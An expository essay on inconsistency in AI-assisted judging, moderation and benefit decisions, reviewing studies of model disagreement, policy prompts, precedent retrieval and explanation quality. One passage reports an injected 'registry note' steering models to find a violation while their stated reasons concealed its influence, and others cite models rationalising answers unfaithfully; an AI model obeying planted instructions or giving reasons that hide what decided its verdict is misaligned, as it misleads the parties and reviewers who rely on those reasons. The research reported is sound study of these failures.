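If two people suffer the same injury in the same kind of accident and sue in the same Wyoming court, the rule entitles them to equal compensation. If one judge follows the rule and the other does not, one plaintiff loses money for no legal reason. A model that always applies the rule would prevent this, and lawyers who could predict the result might settle without a trial. Kieffaber (2025) likewise argues that predictability counts in favour of an AI judge.

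The war-crimes experiment adds a reason to distrust sympathy. Some defendants look more sympathetic than others because they have a skilled lawyer or resemble the judge. When one of them gets mercy this way, the next defendant loses nothing but can still complain of unequal treatment. Formalism at least removes that advantage, although a skilled lawyer can still win with better legal arguments.

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argued that if software could write opinions as persuasive as those of human lawyers, we should accept AI judges as no less reliable than human ones. The repeated appeals expose a weakness in this test. A legal expert found nothing unsound in the models' contradictory analyses of the same dispute, so both might pass. A majority opinion and a dissent can also both be persuasive, but the law makes the majority opinion binding because more judges signed it, whereas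 a model's second answer has no less authority than its first.

### The case for the judge

Posner doubts that a judge should behave like GPT-5. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, he pointed out in an April 2026 lecture that law students apply the law as rigidly as GPT-5 does, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. This is a weak argument by itself, because students could be worse judges for other reasons, such as their lack of experience with trials and witnesses. Their ability to resist being swayed by a likeable defendant might even be a strength that they later lose.

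A better argument is that lawmakers can't foresee every exception to a rule, so they rely on judges to notice the rest. In Fuller's example of a law against sleeping in railway stations, a formalist would fine a passenger who dozed off waiting for a late train, and a sensible judge would not. When lawmakers write a standard, they openly leave part of the decision to judges, so it seems odd to call a judge mistaken for using that discretion.

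This argument can hardly excuse the judges' departures in the Wyoming versions, where the rule gave them no choice. In the South Dakota versions the standard gave them discretion, but they seem to have declined it and tended to apply the law of the accident state, as the older and more mechanical rule requires. Their lean towards full compensation looks more like a sense of justice, since a judge might think that an injured person deserves the whole amount. But Klerman and Spamann chose an ordinary accident, the kind a legislature has in mind when it caps damages, so a judge who ignores the cap there is disagreeing with the law rather than correcting a result that the legislature didn't foresee.

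Both experiments with judges are therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of wisdom. They don't refute the case for discretion, because neither tested judges on a rule that produced an absurd result. Katz and Zamir's scenarios come closer to that test, since they gave people real reason to depart from the rule, and people did weigh justice against it. The study can't show whether they weighed it well or who decided better, because it was designed for questions with no demonstrably correct answer.

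A decision-maker could also be consistent without being formalist, by making an exception in every case like the hospital patient's, so the two camps overstate the conflict between consistency and flexibility. The law often works this way once an appeal court has approved an exception. The models' low noise is therefore compatible with flexible judging in principle, but in these experiments they lacked the ability to give each consideration some weight.

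### The person who writes the instruction

In Katz and Zamir's experiments, how a model treated rules depended on whether it was prompted to follow the law or to do justice. An office that used such a model would still exercise discretion, but whoever wrote the prompt would exercise it once, for everybody. Sentencing guidelines may likewise have moved discretion from judges to prosecutors.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen therefore reject the claim that language models will reduce the role of judges' subjective choices. The choice of model matters as well as the prompt. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that a court or firm buying a legal AI tool is choosing among "competing philosophies of contract". He recommends that users disclose their models and prompts, and that parties who expect AI to help decide their disputes consider naming a "model of record" in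 advance.

Concentrating the choice in a single written instruction can be an advantage, because the instruction is easier to find, criticise and change than the private habits of 61 judges. But nobody can criticise an instruction that the office keeps secret, and a bad one does more damage because it affects every case.

### Who should flip the coin?

Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI behind the scenes, but he wants people to make the close calls. In his lecture he said he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". He was half joking, but a literal coin toss would leave nothing to argue about except the decision to toss. The Virginia judge in the custody dispute lost his post even though a human tossed the coin.

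Posner presumably means that a human judge decides for reasons, which others can then dispute. He doubts that a model's stated reasons produced its decision. The war-crimes experiment raises the same doubt about people. The judges wrote about the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, which apparently had the larger effect, so anyone disputing their written reasons would have missed the main influence on their decisions. A researcher could find that influence only by comparing judges who had seen different versions of the file, and that comparison is far easier to run on a model.

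The argument holds up better if it is about responsibility. A judge can answer critics, learn from being reversed and lose a promotion or a post. Posner stressed that judges work inside a complex institution, subject to higher courts and political pressure. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* goes further and argues that replacing judges would change the legal system even if every outcome and every justification stayed the same. These are good reasons to make a person answerable for the decision, but they don't show that the person must reach it unaided, since a judge could adopt a model's draft and defend it in public. That only works if the judge has considered the draft, because a judge who signs every draft will have little to say in defense of any of them.

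Sending only the close calls to a person is also difficult in practice, because somebody has to recognise them. A court that ran GPT-5 eleven times on the car accident in South Dakota would probably get eleven identical verdicts and conclude that the case was easy. Federal judges who read the same file often reached the opposite verdict. Some of them may have made mistakes, but the model's identical verdicts don't show which ones did.

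## The same post judged by seven moderation systems

Running a second model can sometimes reveal a borderline case that repeated runs of the first one miss. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven automated hate speech detection systems on more than 1.3 million sentences. The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores, so whether a platform removes a post can depend on which system it uses.

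Fasching and Lelkes built the sentences from templates. Each hateful sentence started with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, as in "All woke people are a plague on society". Most also ended with a threat or a call to act. The groups included religions, races, occupations and political camps, and some of the names were slurs. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences, so any difference in a system's scores for two groups came from the group named. Such a difference can be reasonable, since telling people to go back where they came from is a familiar attack on immigrants but makes little sense as an attack on Lutherans.

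Three of the systems were built to screen text: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. The other four were general language models from 2024, which had to rate each text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and decide whether to flag it. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

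### One sentence, seven scores

The study reports average scores for each group, not scores for single sentences, so the table assumes that the sentence about woke people gets each system's average score for hostile sentences about that group. It shows what would happen if a platform removed everything that scored above 0.5, or above 0.6.

| System | Score | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
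| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | Remove | Remove |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | Remove | Remove |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | Remove | Remove |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | Remove | Keep |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | Remove | Keep |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | Keep | Keep |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | Keep | Keep |

Applying the same cut-off to every system exaggerates some of these differences, because the systems use their scores differently. Fasching and Lelkes worked out that Mistral's service flags a text above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. Both would flag this sentence, although Mistral's score is more than twice OpenAI's. But the sentence is less than 0.02 above OpenAI's cut-off, so OpenAI's service might not flag a slightly milder version. Perspective returns only a score, and the platform chooses the cut-off.

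The systems agreed most about the worst slurs. The standard deviation of their seven scores was about 0.1 for three of the slurs, but above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores varied most for groups defined by education, class or a special interest, such as animal rights activists, and least for groups defined by sexual orientation, gender or race. This is partly because scores can't differ much when every system gives a slur nearly the maximum. The definition of hate speech probably explains more of the pattern. It usually covers attacks on people for characteristics such as race or sexual orientation, but it is unclear whether it covers attacks on high school dropouts.

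The systems disagreed even more about positive sentences. Mistral's moderation service gave positive sentences about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored positive sentences containing anti-Black slurs between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. A platform could reasonably ban a slur in any context or allow people to use it affectionately about themselves, but it should make that choice in its own policy rather than leave it to the supplier of its moderation system.

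The main prompt didn't define hate speech, so these figures mostly show how much the systems' default standards for it differ. Fasching and Lelkes also tested ten prompts, some of which included a definition. Each general model's ratings were highly consistent across all ten (Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9), but ratings still differed substantially between models.

Models may agree more when they apply a full policy than when they apply a short definition. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), recent models applied the written policy of the social network Bluesky and usually chose the same label. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. Human annotators who compared the conflicting decisions agreed only weakly on which was better (kappa 0.27), so many of these posts were probably borderline for people too. The answer was clearer in disputes over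 whether a post was sexual or pornographic, where annotators preferred one model's decision 89% of the time.

### Equally accurate models, different verdicts

Equally accurate models can disagree about particular cases, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models each judge 90 of 100 posts correctly. They may never disagree if they make the same ten mistakes, but they disagree about 20 posts if they have no mistakes in common. A platform that compares only accuracy has no reason to prefer either model. Yet its choice determines what happens to those 20 posts, and nobody has justified that choice to the people who wrote them.

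Gomez, Machado and colleagues applied this idea to content moderation in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). They trained the same small language model 40 times on the same examples of toxic text, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model and tested them on four collections of text. For 34% of the texts, at least two versions disagreed with each other. In a second family of models, the figure was 24%.

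As with the repeated appeals, a text counts as disputed if even one version differs from the rest. Two versions picked at random disagreed about only 8.3% of the texts in the first family and 6.9% in the second. The first family's rate is equivalent to a split of about 30 versions to 5 on a typical disputed text. That is far from a coin toss, although Gomez and colleagues compare the result to a judge who tosses a coin in 34% of cases.

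The models were also not very accurate. The published model that set the standard classified 83% of the texts in one collection correctly, but only 58% to 68% in the other three. Greater accuracy limits disagreement, since two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of cases. The versions disagreed more often about texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed about some on which the annotators were unanimous, so borderline content explains only part of the disagreement.

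Once a platform has installed one version, that version can judge the same post the same way every time. A user who tests it repeatedly won't see the conflict, which appears only in comparison with versions the platform never used. Gomez and colleagues argue that this arbitrariness violates procedural justice, because restrictions on speech should follow from a rule, not from a random number the user never sees. They base the argument on a human rights treaty that mainly binds governments, so it has limited legal force against a private platform. The moral argument is strongest for a post that clearly complies with the rules, because it should stay up whichever version the platform installed.

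A platform that uses a language model can get the same effect without training anything. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini check a music platform's playlist requests against a moderation policy. With two versions of the policy, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, the model was right 78.90% and 78.97% of the time, but it reached different verdicts on some requests. In *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, Ganesh (2025) reports inconsistency of over 50% across prompts on several tests of whether models make things up, although accuracy stayed stable. That figure doesn't carry over to moderation, but changing a prompt takes much less work than retraining a model, so a platform can easily switch between equally accurate prompts without noticing whose posts are affected.

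### Advice on breaking a contract

Models can also reach opposite conclusions when they agree on the arithmetic. Rizner and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract. The client had found a more profitable deal and could compensate the other party in full for its loss, a situation lawyers call efficient breach. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, but in the baseline, where the prompt did not tell the model to act as an attorney, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%.

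The models apparently differed over whether a contract is a promise to keep or an option to perform or pay, a question that also divides legal scholars. They still disagreed when asked to act as the client's attorney. Claude Opus 4.1 became 24.4 percentage points more likely to recommend breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 21 points less likely, and GPT-5 stayed at 100%. A clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the rate of recommending breach by 8.9 points on average. Earlier experiments found that such clauses also make people more willing to break a contract.

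The five models were giving advice, not ruling on a case. They might agree on the questions a court would have to decide, such as whether someone had broken the contract and how much they owed. Two good lawyers can also advise a client differently without either getting the law wrong. But a client who consults only one model won't learn that another would recommend the opposite. Rizner works for Filevine, a legal software company, which published the study as a working paper. The models date from 2025, and their successors may give different advice.

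### One model for everyone

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that having everyone use the same model can be worse than having different models that treat people differently. Their main examples are hiring and lending. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but Creel and Hellman think the rejected applicants have no moral complaint, because nobody owes them an efficient hiring process. If every employer buys software with the same quirk, however, the same people are rejected by all of them.

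Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 1,000 wrongful rejections, an average of one per applicant, whatever software the employers use. If the employers' mistakes are independent, almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten. If all the employers use the same model, the same 100 people are rejected by all ten, and the other 900 by none.

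Buying from different companies may not solve this, because models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman therefore suggest keeping several models of about equal accuracy and picking one at random for each decision, which spreads the mistakes over more people.

Creel and Hellman, drawing on Westen, argue that "treat like cases alike" gives no separate reason to reject this proposal, even though two identical applicants could get different answers. If the maxim means that an employer should apply its selection rule consistently, software already does so, and the random draw can be part of the rule. If it means that equally qualified people should get the same result, it only restates the complaint that the software makes mistakes, and they think an employer's mistakes in choosing don't by themselves wrong anyone.

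This reply is much less convincing for courts and platforms. Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, and they allow that people may have a claim when an employer has announced its criteria. Platforms publish their rules and courts apply the law, so people have a claim to a decision under those rules. A platform can also leave up every post that complies, while an employer with one vacancy has to turn down good applicants. If two people post the same joke and a random draw removes only one of the posts, the person who wrote the removed post has the same kind of complaint as the offender who went to prison while the other got probation.

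Using one model across a platform would treat those two people alike, and a single correction would help everyone. But if the model misreads a dialect, people who speak it will be misjudged repeatedly, and an appeal to the same model will probably fail for the same reason. A sensible compromise is to use one model for first decisions and a different model or a person for appeals, and to apply each successful appeal to every copy of the post. This matters most on a platform as large as Meta's, because few users can take their audience elsewhere.

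### Writing the policy as a prompt

Some disagreement between models comes from the rule itself, so a platform can reduce that disagreement by changing the rule or presenting it differently. Traditionally, human annotators labelled posts according to a policy, and engineers trained a model on the labels. Palla and colleagues describe a newer method called policy-as-prompt, in which the platform gives the policy text directly to a language model. The platform can then change a rule by editing a sentence instead of relabelling thousands of posts, and it could show users the same text that the model applied.

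In their tests, accuracy was highest when the policy had bullet points and sections, and lowest when it was wordy. Adding facts and examples helped on average, but not equally for every kind of violation. But any edit can change verdicts the editor didn't mean to change, as the punctuation test showed. It is also hard to tell whether a bad decision came from the policy's wording or the model's interpretation of it. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a history of every prompt, with the reason for each change. On appeal, a reviewer would need this history to know which version of the policy the model had applied.

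### Revising rules until readings agree

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, looked for ambiguous rules and tried to repair them. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and asked five other models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

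They then used a small model to rewrite five ambiguous rules. To test each version, they told one larger model to interpret it in 12 ways, such as narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. If a share p of the 12 readings finds that a reply complies, the disagreement is the entropy

H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

This is 0 when all 12 readings agree, about 0.41 when one differs from the rest, and 1 when they split evenly. The table shows the average over 5,000 new conversations, with the rules shortened.

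| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Do not infringe anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought | Do not violate freedom of thought | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
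| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

In the first three rows, the revision turns a duty to act into a ban. A cake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so readers can disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it clearly meets the revised one. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule about torture requires less. A legislature that replaced a duty to rescue people with a ban on hurting them would also get more consistent verdicts, but its law would no longer require anyone to attempt a rescue. He and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee the result the rule's author intended.

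One model produced all 12 readings, so the experiment doesn't show that different models would agree about the revised rules. A separate test used the five models with the original rules. Telling all five to follow the same interpretive approach usually reduced their disagreement, though how much depended on the rule and the approach.

### Deciding by precedent

A platform can also supply decided cases, as courts do with precedents. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) applied this idea to decisions by both people and AI, and *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A model first summarises a new post in a fixed format that keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word. Software then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided ones. The new post gets the most common label among those that are similar enough to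 it. If none are, it goes to a person.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They also tested a policy change that altered the labels of one post in five. The table shows the percentage of posts that each method assigned to the correct level, averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Original policy | After the change |
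|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Model trained to use retrieved examples | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

CaseLaw needed no retraining after the change, but someone had to relabel the affected precedents. Putting the policy in the prompt worked poorly, but that result comes from a fairly small model, and a leading one might do much better.

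The system was also stable when Lu and colleagues ran it five times on 5,000 posts. The five closest precedents never changed when their own model wrote the summaries, but when GPT-6.1 Sol wrote them, the precedents changed for 11.6% of the safe posts and 7.6% of the rest. A reworded post might still match different precedents.

If the platform discloses the precedents, a user who appeals can argue that the post differs from those that counted against it, or that a moderator decided one of those cases wrongly. But a system that follows past decisions also repeats their mistakes, and Lu and colleagues warn that a cluster of nearly identical cases can cause one error to be counted many times. The system also sends the wrong borderline cases to a person. It refers posts that resemble nothing in the library, but if nine precedents count toward removing a post and seven toward keeping it, the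 system removes it without human review.

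## Whether a model's reasons explain its ruling and help a person challenge it

When a platform shows a user the precedents behind a decision, the user can dispute them one by one. Most models instead justify their verdicts with written reasons, which can be judged by three separate standards. The reasons are faithful if they state the considerations that produced the verdict, legally sound if the law and the facts support the result, and useful to the losing side if they show what would change the result.

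Reasons that meet one of these demands can still fail the others. Suppose the park warden fines a cyclist because he dislikes her, but writes that bicycles are vehicles. That reason may be sound, but it isn't faithful, and it doesn't explain why her friend rode through without a fine. If he wrote down his dislike instead, the reason would be faithful but wouldn't legally justify the fine. A housing office can give a family a faithful and sound reason, such as assets above the limit, and still waste the family's time by not mentioning a second rule that also excludes them.

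### Changing the law and keeping the facts

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested faithfulness by changing the law in a question while keeping the facts the same. They gave models the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and asked whether there had been a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Then they asked the same question about Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment.

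In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. That looks like a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. A model whose verdict depends on the article should therefore answer yes for Article 8 and no for Article 3. A model that reacts only to the facts might answer yes for both and change only the article number in its reasons.

Some verdicts might change after any edit to the question, so the researchers also reworded the Article 8 question without altering its meaning. The table shows how often each change reversed the verdict.

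| Model | Reworded question | Different article | Different article, cases where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14% | 31% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 59% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 41% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% | 37% | 43% |

For every model, changing the article reversed more verdicts than rewording did, so the article probably had some influence. It is harder to say how much influence it should have had, because the same verdict is correct for both articles when the court found a violation of both or of neither. The last column therefore includes only cases in which the court found a violation of exactly one of the two. A model that was always right would reverse every verdict in these cases, but none reversed much more than half.

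Ordinary mistakes also lower the figures in that column. If a model has an independent probability a of being right about each article, its two verdicts differ when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². Qwen3 8B answered 89% of the Article 8 questions in the main sample correctly. At that accuracy on both articles, it should have reversed about 80% of its verdicts, but it reversed 48%. Llama 3.1 8B was right 69% of the time, which predicts a reversal rate of 57%, close to the 53% observed. Mistakes could therefore explain Llama's result, while Qwen seems to have given the article too little weight. With about 30 cases per model, each figure could be off by nearly 20 points in either direction.

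Sadhu and colleagues also replaced Article 8 with a placeholder that has no legal standing, and they treat reversals in this test as a sign of general instability. That seems wrong, because nobody can violate an empty provision, so a careful model should withdraw every finding of a violation. Half of the cases in the sample involved a violation of Article 8, so the Qwen models' reversal rates of 43% and 52% are about what a careful model would produce. Gemma reversed only 10% of its verdicts, so it probably kept finding violations of a provision that doesn't exist, which is better evidence of unfaithful reasons than the main test provides.

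Two other results from the study are less informative than they look. The researchers asked the models what a precedent cited in an American court opinion had established, and tested whether replacing its name with "Doe v. Roe" changed the answer. It did so at most 22% of the time, but the surrounding text often contains enough information to answer without the name, so a good lawyer might not change the answer either. The researchers also used the models' internal calculations to estimate when each one settled on a verdict. No model settled on a human-rights verdict before it named the article, but this is hardly reassuring because the prompt required the models to name the article, and they usually did so in their opening sentence, before they had much chance to settle on a verdict.

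A party could also exploit the fact that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The researchers added a fake "registry note" to the facts, with an instruction to find a violation. The models found one in 73% to 96% of cases, but they would often have done so without the note, which changed the verdict in 19% to 41% of cases. In those cases, the model could still discuss Article 8 fluently in its reasons, even though the note had decided the outcome.

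### Do larger models do better?

The largest model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, reversed 40% of its verdicts when the article changed, a rate well within the range of the smaller models. In a similar test on the subject of US Supreme Court opinions, it reversed 77%, the highest rate of any model. A 14-billion-parameter model trained for legal reasoning reversed 33% of its verdicts on the human-rights cases, so legal training didn't clearly help.

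All of these models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Sadhu and colleagues cite Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that even leading models sometimes rationalise an answer after the fact. They also cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which something in the prompt swayed a model's answer but the model's explanation never mentioned it. So the problem is not confined to small models. But neither finding shows how often a leading model's legal verdict ignores the law it cites, and we can't infer that rate from the figures for small models.

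### An exam for Polish procurement judges

A model can base its verdict on the law it cites and still misread that law. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, for example when a losing bidder complains that the authority should have rejected the winning bid. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik 2.6 on the Chamber's qualifying exam.

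Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a fictional dispute. The researchers worked under the same time limits, did not see the questions in advance and submitted the models' first answers uncorrected. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search a database of legislation, commentary and earlier rulings. The official examiners marked the judgments. Passing required 50 of 100 points and no fundamental errors.

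The models did fairly well on multiple choice. GPT-4.1 answered 74% correctly and Bielik 70%, while Claude got 20 right out of the 30 it finished in time. All three failed the written part. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the written answers, giving it the official marking criteria and a correct legal analysis, and the table compares its marks with the examiners'.

| Model | Use of legal provisions, examiners (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, examiners | Total, GPT-4o |
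|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The examiners objected to several kinds of error. All three judgments had the wrong number of judges on the panel. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it was deciding, and its ruling on costs didn't match its reasoning. Claude's judgment cited provisions that don't exist, misidentified the type of signature on a document and miscalculated deadlines. GPT-4.1's judgment, which one examiner said "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", confused the content of a bid with its supporting documents, then used loosely related case law to solve a legal problem the dispute didn't raise.

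Claude's ruling was largely correct but its reasoning was not, which complicates an appeal. A reviewer who decides the case afresh would uphold the result, but a deferential reviewer who examines the reasoning might have to send the case back. The losing bidder could also spend money disputing a miscalculated deadline that did not affect the outcome.

The models were much better at extracting individual facts. In 101 earlier cases, GPT-4.1 correctly answered an average of 98.6% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the other bidders had received notice of the appeal. Ordinary software then turned the answers into prepared sentences. A lawyer can check a date or a fee against the file in seconds, but finding the flaw in a long argument takes expertise. The polished style of GPT-4.1's judgment initially misled even the examiners.

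The test covers only one dispute and one judgment per model, and the examiners seem to have known that software wrote the judgments, which might have made them stricter. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, leading models from 2026 made only a few errors on a law school admission test, so they would probably do better on the Polish exam than the 2025 models tested here. It is hard to predict how much better, because the 2025 models' multiple-choice results were a poor guide to how they did on the written part.

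The failure of automatic marking matters just as much for anyone who hopes to use one model to check another's reasons. GPT-4o was given the correct analysis but still awarded almost full marks for legal provisions that the examiners considered worthless. It scored three judgments of very different quality within five points of one another. An office relying only on its marks would have concluded that all three models could write good judgments.

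### A true reason that doesn't help

Even accurate reasons may not give a person recourse, meaning something they can change, correct or show to get a different decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. Given the rules and the application, the model Gemma 4 12B explained that the family's assets were above the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduces its assets below $100,000 and reapplies, the office will refuse it again because of the home.

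To find such failures, Arunkumar V wrote programs that apply simplified versions of seven real sets of rules. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid. The other four control access to computer systems, such as who may open a shared document. For each refusal, the program lists every minimal set of facts that is enough to cause it. A model then explains the refusal, a second model extracts the facts given as reasons, and the program checks whether any change to those facts would get the request approved. The check gave the same result for 95% of 200 explanations when the author extracted the facts by hand.

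If the separate reasons for a refusal are the sets of facts R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub>, …, R<sub>k</sub>, and C is the set of changeable facts in the explanation, then the explanation gives recourse exactly when

C ∩ R<sub>i</sub> ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k

The explanation must include at least one fact from every reason, because any reason it doesn't address will still cause a refusal. The family's two reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that mentions only assets fails. A single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. That usually happened in one access system, where the reasons shared a fact about the user's role. In each of the other six, 95% to 100% of the refusals with several reasons had no single reason that gave recourse.

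Arunkumar V tested 20 models on 210 refusals, most of which had several reasons. The table shows how often explanations from 12 of the models gave recourse.

| Model | All seven systems | Three benefit systems | All seven, when asked to name every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 90% | 98% |
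| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94% | 87% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 77% | 74% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 70% | 50% | 84% |
| Phi-4 14B | 57% | 36% | 72% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40% | 11% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 9% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23% | 7% | 84% |

The other eight models scored between 24% and 67% on all seven systems. The leading models have nearly solved the problem under ordinary conditions, but an agency that runs a small model to save money could mislead most applicants who have several problems. Part of the remedy is simple, since adding one sentence that asked for every rule raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 23% to 84%. Letting models reason before they answered raised the scores of Qwen3 14B and three others from 40–77% to 89–99%.

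Even good models do worse when there are more reasons to explain. With two reasons, the explanations from the five leading commercial models gave recourse 99% of the time. With four or more, the figure fell to 84%, and for the 11 smallest models it was 12%. In these cases, a person has to change four or five facts on average and may find a complete explanation hard to follow.

The usual checks on explanations miss this failure. Among explanations that contained at least one complete, true reason, 37% would have left the person with another refusal. When Arunkumar V asked GPT-6 Luna to rate whether the reasons were correct, its ratings barely distinguished explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't. In a random pair with one of each, the explanation that gave recourse got the higher rating about 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When the question was instead whether acting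 on the explanation would work, the figure rose to 97%. A strong model can check explanations well when it has the full rules and a precise question, at least if the rules are exact, so GPT-4o's poor marking of the Polish judgments doesn't rule out automatic checking.

These scores overstate how much the explanations would help a real applicant. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it never mentions that change. In a separate test, 13 models addressed their explanations to the applicant, and a program applied only the changes that an explanation stated or clearly implied. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, although 37% to 95% of the explanations had passed the original check. The second test is somewhat too strict, since a family told that its assets are too high can work out that they must come down.

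Sometimes there is no useful advice to give a refused applicant. When the program treats facts such as citizenship and old criminal convictions as fixed, no change could help in 86% of the public-housing refusals with several reasons. The share was 70% for student aid and 45% for food assistance. Arunkumar V gave every possible combination of facts equal weight, so these are not shares of real applicants. But some real applicants must be in this position, and the study did not measure whether models' explanations make this clear to them.

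An agency that already has such a program can use it to produce the reasons and leave only the wording to the model. When three small models received every reason in the prompt, their explanations gave recourse 95% of the time on average. This won't work for a borderline case, because someone must settle the facts before the program runs. The program records the family's home as either suitable to live in or not. If the roof has fallen in, competent officials might disagree about whether the home is suitable, and the family should dispute the decision instead of selling the house.

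### Enough for a review, or enough to win

The family would then be trying to reverse the last decision because it may have been wrong, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls contestability. Recourse means seeking a better decision next time, on the assumption that the last one was correct. The two often require different information, since advice about recourse must concern things a person can change, while the best evidence of discrimination concerns things they can't, like race or age.

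Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard. This seems right for someone who has only a letter to go on, because people who had to prove the error before anybody looked at the file would rarely get a review.

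Their main example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom an algorithm rejected after a personality test. If he learned that a better test score would have got him an interview, that could reasonably trigger a review. To win, he would also have to show that his illness caused the low score and that it had little bearing on the job. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that the illness hadn't affected his work, but another applicant with the same score might have no such reports.

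The information about Behm's score is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how a different fact would have changed the result. Companies can easily produce such explanations, but many are true of any one decision and the company can choose which to disclose. Behm might also have got the interview with a doctorate, but knowing that would not help him detect discrimination. A model might reject a black woman and also reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Testing every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical, because three characteristics have seven combinations and ten have 1,023.

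Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit is necessary because unlimited questions could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Case workers cost money, but without them, people who already understand statistics or can pay someone who does will benefit most.

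For some errors, showing the person the file is simpler and works better than giving a counterfactual explanation. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her file contains the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio, but she could spot it herself if the bank showed her the file.

### Weak and strong grounds for a challenge

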